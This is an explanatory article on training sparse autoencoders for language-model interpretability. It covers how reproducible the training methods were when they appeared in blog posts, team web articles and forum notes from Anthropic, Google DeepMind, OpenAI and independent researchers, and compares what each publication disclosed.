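# Publishing sparse autoencoder research as blog posts, and whether others could reproduce the training methods

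## What does someone need to know to train a sparse autoencoder again?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It became popular for language models in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since trained sparse autoencoders on their own large models, and many academics and independent researchers have trained them on open ones. Much of the early advice on training appeared in articles on team websites, short informal notes and forum posts, and people disagree about whether outsiders could train comparable autoencoders from what those posts disclosed. To judge this, readers need a rough idea of how many details training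 involves.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A single position in that list, called a neuron, is a poor unit to study because it can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a long web article from Anthropic, describes one neuron in a very small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. This can work because only a few concepts are present at once.

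A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, into a list $f$ of $m$ feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on by some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The number of features, $m$, is the dictionary size, and it usually exceeds $n$ by a wide margin: Bricken and colleagues went from 512 features up to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

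$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, the sparsity coefficient, so every active feature adds to the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss and holds every feature direction to a fixed length. Without that constraint, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

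A toy example of this trade-off has a model with two neurons, a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a decoder bias of zero. The activation vector is (3, 4). Features one and two can rebuild it exactly by firing at 3 and 4, which adds up to 7. Feature three can rebuild it alone by firing at 5. With $\lambda = 1$ the losses are 7 and 5, so using feature three alone is better. Lowering its activation to 4.5 gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6), a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of 4.75, the lowest possible. The penalty has made the feature fire too weakly, which researchers call shrinkage. An encoder that copies the three directions computes 3, 4 and 5 before its biases, and biases of −4, −4 and −0.5 then give exactly 0, 0 and 4.5. If $\lambda$ is 4, the best activation drops to 3, with a squared error of 4. If $\lambda$ is 10 or more, the loss is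 lowest when every feature is off.

The value of $\lambda$ therefore matters a great deal, but readers can't interpret it or compare it across papers without knowing how the loss is computed and how the activations are scaled. Bricken and colleagues print the formula with a plain squared norm, as above, but explain in a note beneath it that their error is a mean over the vector's entries while their penalty is a sum. For a layer of 512 neurons, a reader who coded the formula and skipped the note would apply a penalty 512 times too weak. The right value also depends on the scale of the activations. Cunningham and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00086 in some of their main experiments. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short notes from its interpretability team, suggests 5 as a default, after rescaling the activations so that one value means the same thing for models of different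 sizes.

### Why it is hard to tell whether training worked

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder against the true features in a toy model, but nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the root of the evaluation problem. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to judge training runs by and found none satisfactory. They tried a measure of total information, but it could favour runs with hundreds of features active per token over much sparser ones. Instead, they read features by hand, counted how often features fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models with a known answer. Six months later Anthropic still lacked what it called a "gold-standard method". It used the training loss as a proxy, and warned that losses at different sparsity coefficients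 are not comparable.

In practice people watch a handful of numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The reconstruction error measures how far $\hat{x}$ lies from $x$. Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the real activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text. On the most common scale, 100% means no damage and 0% means damage as bad as deleting the layer's output. Anthropic reported these figures for three autoencoders with 131,072 features each, trained on a one-layer model:

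| Sparsity coefficient | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

No single row is the correct choice. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the same kind of trade-off and looked for a bend in the curve that would mark a natural place to stop, but the curve was smooth throughout.

Each metric also has its own problem. High percentages of recovered loss make the autoencoder look better than it is, because they are measured against deleting a layer outright, which is easy to beat. Bricken and colleagues regard their own percentages as overestimates. The raw damage can look much worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly as if the model had to choose among 40 equally likely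 next tokens instead of 25. L0 can also change sharply when the error barely does. In some cases at Anthropic, doubling the training and halving the number of features changed the squared error by under 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

Dead features never or almost never fire, so they waste capacity. How many there are depends on how long a feature must stay silent to count as dead. Bricken and colleagues reset features that had not fired for 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activation vectors at their batch size. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, a feature counts as dead if it has not fired in 10 million vectors. A feature that fires once in 50 million vectors would usually be alive under the first definition and dead under the second. Bricken and colleagues also found a large group of features that fired about once in ten million tokens. Almost none of them made sense to a human reader, but a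 simple count of dead features would miss many of them.

Measuring interpretability directly is inconclusive. A common automated method has a language model describe a feature and then predict its activations from the description. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomised weights, which ought to contain little worth interpreting. Its features got a higher median score than those from the trained transformer. Many of the random transformer's features fired on a single token, which made them easy to describe. The trained transformer's features scored higher when humans rated them.

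Different measures can also favour different autoencoders. Shu and colleagues compared five that Google DeepMind had trained on one layer of its Gemma 2 2B model, differing only in sparsity. The share of variance explained rose steadily from 0.824 at an L0 of 22 to 0.941 at an L0 of 472. Absorption, a fault in which the expected feature does not activate and a related one activates instead, was lowest at an L0 of about 175 and more than twice as high at 472. Two people could therefore both report success with different settings if one tuned for reconstruction and the other tuned to reduce absorption.

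### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting the same result with the original code and data, while replication means getting a consistent result with an independent implementation, model or dataset. Cunningham and colleagues published their code, so anyone can attempt a reproduction. In a later note, Anthropic describes replicating two newer designs. TopK autoencoders keep only the K largest feature activations for each token, and Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Anthropic's team made some of its own implementation choices and tuned both designs less than its standard autoencoders, but still found that they gave a clearly better trade-off between L0 and error. A written description matters most for replication, since someone who runs the original code can succeed without understanding the training method.

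Whether two training runs count as "consistent" depends on what is compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than those trained with the basic loss above. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Dan Braun and colleagues had reported that their training runs were robust across two seeds. These findings need not conflict, because two runs can reach much the same error and L0 with different features.

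Some features reappear across seeds. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small model from different seeds, and a feature for Arabic script in one had a close counterpart in the other, with an activation correlation of 0.91 (though they had picked their examples for ease of analysis). On a larger scale, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features which reappear across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually and seem to be different ways of dividing a shared low-dimensional region. So a newcomer whose autoencoder matches the published error, L0 and recovered loss, and finds the more stable features, has replicated the work by any reasonable standard. Requiring the same feature list would be too strict, since the original researchers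 wouldn't reproduce it either if they changed their seed.

### What a complete recipe states

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), call these networks "difficult to train due to their extreme sparsity", and small slips can matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) carry a correction: an earlier version gave the range for the random starting weights as ±1/n where it should have been ±1/√n. For a layer of 512 neurons that is 0.002 instead of 0.044, a factor of about 23. The number of choices is large as well. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for a shared training library, gives a sample run on a tiny model that fixes some two dozen values. A recipe that somebody else could follow without guessing would cover these items:

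| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Equations | They fix the activation function, the form of the penalty, and whether errors are summed or averaged. |
| Initialisation | Poor starting weights or biases can leave many features dead from the outset. |
| Optimiser | The rule for updating weights affects the number of dead features and interacts with any fixed length for feature directions. |
| Learning rate and schedules | Too high a rate kills features; warm-up and decay change where training ends up. |
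| Batch size | Small batches can also produce dead features, and step counts mean nothing without it. |
| Training length | Rare features need many examples. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, Bricken and colleagues 8 billion. |
| Sparsity coefficient | It sets the balance between L0 and error, and it needs its units. |
| Data and preprocessing | The text, the model, the layer, the shuffling and the scaling together define what the autoencoder learns from. |
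| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries find rarer features and need more data: 4 billion tokens for 16,000 features and 16 billion for a million, in one Google DeepMind suite. |
| Random seeds | They allow an exact rerun, and several of them show how far results vary by chance. |
| Ablations | Removing one choice at a time shows which parts of the recipe a newcomer can drop. |
| Failed attempts | They save other groups from paying for the same dead end. |
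| Evaluation code | It pins down terms such as "dead" and "loss recovered". |
| Training code | It settles whatever the prose omits or misprints. |
| Trained weights | Others can inspect the claimed features, or compare their own, without a training run. |

Ablations are easy to undervalue, but they help a newcomer decide which parts of a training recipe to work on most, which a list of settings can't do. Bricken and colleagues shuffled tokens from many different texts so that each batch would be varied, and Shu and colleagues describe shuffling as a serious engineering problem once the dataset reaches terabytes. Yet *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes*, a forum post that ranks five parts of the recipe for a one-layer model, puts shuffling last, as something that may not matter at all. It ranks dictionary size first and resetting dead features second. The ranking is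 based only on L0 and recovered loss, which the post notes may not capture interpretability, and it may not hold for larger models.

### The forms of publication

A team web article is a long piece that a research group publishes on its own site, such as Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. A short update is a brief note about work in progress, published on the same kind of site. Anthropic asks readers to treat its *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A forum post appears on a public discussion site such as LessWrong, usually under the names of individual researchers and with readers' comments below. A preprint is a paper in academic format that researchers post to a public repository without waiting for peer review. A peer-reviewed paper is one that referees have recommended to a journal or conference. Blog-first publication means releasing work on a team site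 or forum before, or instead of, a preprint or peer-reviewed paper.

One line of work can appear in several of these forms. Cunningham and colleagues credit an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted on the Alignment Forum with motivating their 2023 preprint. The preprint then became a paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The author order changed, so the conference paper is listed under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

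## Why did interpretability teams publish on their own sites and on forums first?

The practice predates the work on sparse autoencoders and goes back to Distill, an online machine-learning journal that launched in 2017 and specialised in interactive articles. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who wrote an early essay on the journal's purpose, later worked at Anthropic and co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*.

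### The journal behind the habit

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is about the explaining that researchers skip and their readers then have to do. In a group of $N$ people who all need to follow each other's research, each person's effort is roughly $a + bN$, where $a$ is the effort of explaining one's own work and $b$ is the effort of understanding somebody else's. A small increase in $a$ can save many times more effort than it adds if it lowers $b$. For example, if a researcher spends five hours writing up how she got rid of dead features, and 100 readers each save two hours as a result, the field saves 195 hours overall.

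In a side note more directly relevant to training recipes, the essay observes that individuals often have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because the developed version isn't publishable in the traditional sense.

Distill set out to give explanations and interactive diagrams the standing of real publications. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers, and Distill (2018) reported over a million readers. Some articles linked to notebooks of runnable code, in which readers could regenerate a diagram or start a new experiment within minutes. The editors called this "active reproducibility". About 6,000 people had opened a notebook, some 3% of those who saw the links. Every article also had a public GitHub repository, where referees left their reviews and anyone could trace later changes. The editors worried that their high standards might lead authors to hold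 back early results until they had matured. They considered options for early-stage work but changed nothing at that point.

In August 2019 Distill tried publishing a debate. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had released a paper that May about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Distill published comments on the paper with the team's replies, introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The comments could contain new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed a different mechanism for one surprising result and estimated that this mechanism explained at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) thanked the commenters for replicating and expanding on its results.

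### Why the editors gave up on running a journal

Distill stopped taking new papers in July 2021 because its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours helping with the diagrams and prose of some early articles, and then had to decide whether to accept work they had helped to write. Critics also accused the journal of existing to promote its editors, who wrote a fair share of what it published. Distill (2021) reports that the editors held back several of their own articles because of this criticism, though they thought readers would have valued them.

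The editors had also lost faith in the original plan, which was that a journal would make institutions take unusual formats seriously. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions did so wherever the work was published, and that conservative ones still didn't. They thought authors were held back by the effort of making such articles and the rare mix of scientific and design skill required, rather than by a shortage of venues.

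The editors recommended self-publication for most articles because it is fast, doesn't require a paper to fit a journal's scope, and lets authors choose the format. They also thought the incentives were better, since authors who arrange their own informal review want it done quickly, while journal referees are often overloaded and have no stake in speed. They acknowledged that formal review has benefits but doubted that it was very effective at catching errors.

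They did see one problem with self-publication. People may assume that an article on an organisation's blog belongs to that organisation, and outside collaborators may feel less welcome. Their solution was a separate website for each project, like the one the researcher David Ha had made for his *World Models* article.

The earliest articles on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* date from December 2021, five months after Distill went on hiatus. Anthropic's team thinks interpretability research gains a lot from interactive articles, and writes on the site, "Previously we would have submitted to Distill". Instead, the team followed Ha's example and built a website. It took the name from Distill's Circuits Thread, a series that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. The site has its own address and its introduction leaves room for collaborations with other institutions, but most readers know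 it as Anthropic's, so it is only partly neutral ground.

### What a web page can hold

*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020) identifies five benefits of interactive articles, including connecting people with data and reducing cognitive load. Connecting people with data matters most for sparse autoencoders, because a PDF about a dictionary of 4,096 features can show a few dozen of them at best, and the reader has to trust that the choice was fair.

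Bricken and colleagues published a browsable page for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Each page shows the passages of text that activate the feature and the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A second view shows all the features active on each token of 25 texts, and a third is a map that places similar features close together. Each feature has a code, such as A/1/2357, so readers can look up any feature the article mentions. They can also browse features it doesn't mention, which helps them check whether the examples were cherry-picked. The browser is much less helpful for reproducing the work, because it shows the results of training but doesn't explain the training method.

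It is also expensive. Distill's editors had named effort and design skill as the bottleneck, and a company could pay for both. Few people working alone could have matched the interface for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Brian Chen built with support from Carter and which replaced a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken.

Web posts are also easier to correct, though this is a smaller advantage. When Anthropic found that it had misprinted the range for the starting weights, it could put the right value where the next reader would look. Preprint repositories accept revised versions too, so the web is mostly just more convenient. Distill also kept a public history of changes, which let earlier readers see exactly what had changed since their visit.

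Publishing on their own sites also let teams include invited comments with their papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* has a section headed "Comments & Replications", an idea Bricken and colleagues credit to the original Circuits Thread and Distill's discussion article. In one comment, Neel Nanda, who was then outside Anthropic, reported that the core results seemed to replicate on an open model. Readers could therefore see a first independent test alongside the claim, which is rare in a conference paper. But the authors chose the commenters from people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, whereas at Distill an editor mediated between authors and critics and could reject an article.

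### Notes in the spirit of a lab meeting

Long interactive articles take months to write. Most of the Circuits Updates are quick to write but can be hard to read, which fits poorly with the argument of *Research Debt*. They do address the 2018 worry that early results go unshared.

The first update listed on the Thread dates from May 2023. Four more followed by March 2024, with gaps of up to six months, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still calling them "monthly updates". By November 2025 Anthropic had dropped the word "monthly" from the notice at the top, but the rest of the wording was still in place in June 2026. In the notice, Anthropic says that some notes describe emerging work on which the team expects to publish more in the coming months, and that others are minor points it shares because the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about them". It asks readers to treat both kinds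 like remarks at a lab meeting.

A note may summarize a finished paper, or it may be the only record of a minor point that never becomes one. A June 2026 note by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson summarizes a paper. They average a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder, so that a long reply yields one short list of features instead of thousands of lists. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. The note names the open model and the chat dataset and credits an editor from the team, but it refers readers to the full paper for further details, so anyone repeating the work would start there.

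### Google DeepMind and the forums

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format on 19 April 2024 with *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), which introduced a batch of short reports on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Nanda had joined the company by then. The post credits Anthropic's updates as the inspiration and, like them, compares the format to a lab meeting. The reports covered early steps, small investigations, replications and negative results, which the team described as snippets that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". The team tried to state its confidence in each result and expected to be wrong about some of them.

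The team reported that "ghost grads", an extra loss term Anthropic had suggested in January 2024 for reducing dead features, did worse than resetting those features until the team modified it. It had also tried to train autoencoders on compressed versions of Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from known programs, and had so much difficulty that it now doubted the approach. In a snippet on steering GPT-2 XL, an older open model, the authors acknowledge that most of their autoencoder's features were dead and that they don't consider it a particularly good one. Authors who expect hostile referees have good reason to retrain such an autoencoder before mentioning it, or to leave the experiment out.

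In the same post, Google DeepMind announced a forthcoming paper on an improved architecture, so the team was putting its main findings in papers and the rest on the forum. That division didn't last, and the team later used forum posts for some of its most consequential news. LessWrong's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists a post in which the team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. The team also used a forum post to announce its wider move to what Google DeepMind calls pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day, Nanda mentions having published two posts on the subject.

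People outside the large laboratories had been posting work on sparse autoencoders for some time, as Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe in their account of related work. An interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer transformer. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith partially replicated it, as did Robert Huben. Smith then moved to a six-layer model, working first on one of its internal layers and then on the main stream of activations between layers, and Cunningham tested whether a language model could explain the resulting features. A preprint by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues followed. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and his co-authors with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while the Anthropic team was still exploring them as one approach among several. A forum post could therefore establish who had done what first,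 at least when later authors were willing to cite it.

The forums listed posts by laboratory staff alongside everyone else's. A day after DeepMind's update, AI Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page showed it a few lines above Eoin Farrell's experiments with another way of making autoencoders sparse. Posts varied widely in length. Estimated reading times for interpretability posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, range from four minutes to 38 for a post on the errors that sparse autoencoders leave behind. Distill's ideas also appeared on the forums. AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, which covers explanation and teaching, quotes *Research Debt* at length. Companies other than Anthropic have also published their teams' work as web articles. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, appeared on the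 company's own site.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

These groups give fairly modest reasons for publishing this way. Anthropic wanted interactive articles and had lost the journal that published them. Distill's editors thought self-publication was faster and freer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both explain that they published short notes because the results might interest other researchers but didn't amount to a paper. Anthropic addresses its notes to researchers "working actively in this space", and Google DeepMind expected its snippets to interest mostly people who already worked in interpretability, especially on sparse autoencoders. Newcomers may find such notes short on detail because the teams wrote them for people who already had a working setup.

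None of these statements mentions competition or confidentiality, so outsiders who give those as motives are inferring them. The inference is plausible, since a company that runs its own site decides what to leave out, no referee can demand more, and the articles are good publicity. The notices can't settle the matter, because a company with such motives would have little reason to disclose them. Olah and Carter considered a related suspicion in 2017, that researchers explain their work badly because they don't want competitors to catch up. They accepted that this happens, but in their experience most good researchers weren't much influenced by this motive, and a note beside the passage acknowledges that the view may not be cynical enough. They wrote this before Anthropic existed and before interpretability teams belonged to companies with rival products at this scale, so it is weak evidence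 about the years since 2023.

Independent researchers probably had more practical reasons. LessWrong requires no academic affiliation, posting takes minutes, and the people best able to comment already read it. This, too, is an inference from how the forum works.

### What would have appeared otherwise?

Many of the short notes are better compared with no publication at all than with a full paper. Anthropic's team did not expect to write papers about its minor points, and DeepMind's had already decided that its snippets did not amount to a paper. Without the updates, a few of these results might have appeared in an appendix or a workshop paper, but most would probably have stayed internal, especially the failed experiments. Even a partial description of a training trick, though poor as a methods section, gave outsiders more information than they would otherwise have had.

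The argument has a limit, because each team decides when its work is good enough for a paper, and a team that can easily publish half-finished work has less reason to finish it. Nobody can tell from the notes alone how many papers went unwritten for this reason.

*Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the long articles, was mature work by a large team. It could clearly have been a formal paper, since Cunningham and colleagues took similar research through a preprint to a leading conference. Anthropic put the article's 2024 successor, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on the preprint server arXiv in 2026. But Anthropic's team says it would have sent its articles to Distill rather than a conference. There they would have kept their interactive diagrams and been reviewed by an editor and referees, with the reviews open for anyone to read.

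## How much of the training method did the original publications disclose?

Anthropic published most of the settings it used to train sparse autoencoders, but little of the evidence behind them and none of the code. Cunningham and colleagues covered training in a short appendix to their 2023 preprint and linked to their code for the remaining details.

The table below shows which parts of a complete training recipe each of five publications disclosed. *Towards Monosemanticity* has a long appendix on training, and Anthropic revised the method in notes published in April 2024 and January 2025. Between the two notes, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

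| Item | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full, with one wrong matrix shape |
| Initialisation | Standard scheme named | Not in the paper | Full | Refers to April note | Full, misprinted at first |
| Optimiser | Adam, no settings | Adam, no settings | Adam, with settings | Refers to April note | Adam, with settings |
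| Learning rate | No value | 0.001 | 0.00005, with schedule | Found by a sweep, no value | 0.0002, with schedule |
| Batch size | 8,192 | Not in the paper | 2,048 or 4,096 | Refers to April note | 32,768 |
| Training length | 1 million steps | 5 to 50 million vectors, 1 to 3 passes | 200,000 steps by default | No value | No value |
| Sparsity coefficient | In a linked table of runs | Given by experiment | 5 | 5 | "Around 10", later 20 |
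| Data and preprocessing | Full | Corpus named | Preprocessing only | Scaling and layer; corpus in general terms | Preprocessing only |
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 | Half to 8 times the layer's width | 131,072 in the results | 1, 4 and 34 million | No value |
| Random seeds | Two models compared, no values | Not in the paper | None | None | None |
| Ablations | Anecdotes | A few comparisons | None shown | None shown | None shown |
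| Failed attempts | Several | Trouble with some layers | Two, briefly | One, briefly | None |
| Evaluation code | None | Public repository | None | None | None |
| Training code | None | Public repository | None | None | None |
| Trained weights | None | See repository | None | None | None |

Most of what a newcomer could copy is in the upper rows of the table, from the equations down to the sparsity coefficient. Anthropic usually gave a number or a rule for these items, and in April 2024 it gave one for all of them. The rows on ablations, code and weights are nearly empty. Anthropic mentioned several failed attempts but rarely gave figures for them.

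The preprint's written description is less detailed. Cunningham and colleagues name the optimiser and learning rate, and say that a run took under an hour on a single A40 graphics processor, but the batch size and starting weights are only in the code. The appendix gives one to three passes over the data, while the caption to the main comparison of interpretability gives ten. They report that when they trained on the layers of neurons inside the model, rather than the stream of activations between layers, many features died. When the dictionary was twice the size of the layer, more than half of its features could be too inactive to interpret. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more features alive, but they don't report how many more.

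OpenAI released more than either. It published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with code, a full set of trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for their features. The viewer also lets outsiders browse the features of a 16-million-feature autoencoder that OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but in the paper OpenAI promised trained autoencoders only for open models.

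### The appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues wrote much of their appendix as advice for people who want to train their own autoencoders, and parts of it are very precise. They ran their small transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and took 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. Training used just over 8 billion of these, without repeats. They chose the Pile over Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce.

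Bricken and colleagues describe their procedure for resetting dead features in more detail than any other part of their method. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they compute the loss on a random 819,200 inputs. For each dead feature, they then pick one input with probability proportional to its squared loss, which favours inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. They point the feature's decoder and encoder vectors in the direction of that input, set the encoder vector's length to a fifth of the average among live features, and set the feature's bias to zero. This makes the revived feature fire weakly at first, so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network. Finally, they reset the optimiser's state for every weight they changed. They warn that resetting features too often makes training diverge.

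A reader could program all of this from the description, but would have to guess the learning rate. Bricken and colleagues tried several rates and found that lower ones did better if training ran for long enough, but they don't report which one they chose or the settings they used for Adam, their optimiser.

They also explain the lack of proper ablations. Theory and "empirical ablations" supported their changes to a standard autoencoder, they write, but they made the changes at different times and the changes can interact, so they "do not provide rigorous ablation experiments". The team had therefore made some comparisons, but readers got a list of the changes in rough order of importance, with intuitions and anecdotes for each.

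That list aged quickly. Its first architectural change is to subtract the decoder's bias from the input before encoding, because the autoencoder had failed on some toy problems without this step. Six months later Anthropic left the step out. It had also stopped resetting dead features, which was third on the list, and it now lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, which hadn't helped in 2023. The earlier advice may still have been right for the earlier setup. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't limit what an autoencoder can compute, since the encoder's own bias can absorb it:

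$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$$

The subtraction can only change where training starts and how it proceeds, and its effect may depend on the other settings. Without ablations, a newcomer in early 2024 couldn't tell which items on the list would still matter if other parts of the recipe changed.

### The April 2024 recipe

The note of April 2024, by Tom Conerly and four colleagues, is the nearest thing to a complete recipe that Anthropic published in these years. It starts from a new loss:

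$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \|W_{d,i}\|_2$$

Here $\|W_{d,i}\|_2$ is the length of feature $i$'s direction. In 2023 every direction had length one. Now a direction can have any length, because the penalty grows with that length and can't be reduced by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. Anthropic believed this was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

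Before training, the team shuffles the activation vectors and multiplies them all by one constant, chosen so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$ for a layer of $n$ neurons, or about 22.6 for 512 neurons. Both biases start at zero. The decoder's directions start out random, all with the same length, between 0.05 and 1. The team says it sets this length "in an unprincipled way" and suggests 0.1 for most cases. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, so it initially detects each feature along the same direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

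The team then trains with Adam, setting its two averaging constants to 0.9 and 0.999 and using no weight decay, a term that pulls weights towards zero. They also clip the gradient so that its overall length never exceeds 1. By default, training runs for 200,000 steps with 2,048 or 4,096 vectors per step. The learning rate stays at 0.00005 for the first 160,000 steps, then falls linearly to zero. The sparsity coefficient rises from 0 to 5 over the first 10,000 steps and stays there.

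Even with the larger batch, this is only 819 million vectors, about a tenth of the 2023 figure. Anthropic doesn't comment on the difference, but it calls the step count and learning rate reasonable defaults and says it varies both according to scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many small runs to predict good settings for a larger one. A companion note in the same update explains the approach with an autoencoder trained on a four-layer model. The compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of steps. The team tried many combinations of the two, with the learning rate and batch size fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute. It expected the details to change with the model and the layer, and suggested that other groups run similar analyses, which would mean a lot of training before the main run for a newcomer with one graphics card.

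The April note also gives results that a newcomer could aim for, from both a one-layer model and a four-layer one. In the four-layer model, at a coefficient of 5, one of the neuron layers had an L0 of 69.9 with 92.9% of the loss recovered, and the residual stream between layers had an L0 of 33.2 with 90.4% recovered. L0 varied by a factor of two despite the rescaling, so a coefficient of 5 is a starting point for a search. Anthropic didn't release the small models either, so outsiders could compare their numbers with these but couldn't rerun the experiments.

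The team wrote, "We haven't ablated every decision", and thought some of the recipe could probably be simpler. It accepted a change only if the change consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or left the loss roughly equal and made the setup simpler. The team checked this across sparsity coefficients, dictionary sizes and models. It published the rule but not the comparisons, so readers couldn't see how much each part of the recipe contributed. For example, the team suspected that better starting weights might make gradient clipping unnecessary, but it didn't report how much clipping helped.

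### The same method on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues describe their training briefly and refer readers to the April note for details. They state the dictionary sizes, the coefficient of 5 and the layer, which is halfway through the model. They don't state the learning rates, the number of steps or the exact text, which they call similar to parts of the data Anthropic used to train the model. To choose the learning rates, they ran sweeps at several smaller compute budgets, found that the best rate fell roughly as a power of compute, and extrapolated. They don't give the exponent, so a reader would have to repeat the sweeps. Nobody outside Anthropic can obtain Sonnet's activations, so outsiders can't reproduce the training and can at most apply the method to another model.

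A newcomer can learn more from their figures on dead features. In April, Anthropic had reported that under 1% of its features were dead at the end of training, and that it could raise the dictionary size to single-digit millions "without issues". On Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. The two reports don't strictly conflict, since the April results came from smaller models, but anyone who followed the April note at a larger scale would have run into a problem it had described as solved. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features, but they offered no remedy. OpenAI's researchers reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that their own changes left few dead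 features even at their largest scale, and they released code.

The descriptions of the preprocessing also differ slightly. In the April note, Anthropic scales the vectors so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$. Templeton and colleagues scale them so that their average squared length is $n$. The two rules agree only if all the vectors are equally long. If half have length 1 and half have length 3, the average length is 2, but the square root of the average squared length is about 2.24, so vectors scaled by the April rule are 12% longer. A few extremely long vectors would widen the gap. Since Templeton and colleagues describe their account as an overview of the April method, they probably used the same procedure and described it loosely. Readers can't tell which rule was used, and the choice slightly changes what a coefficient of 5 means.

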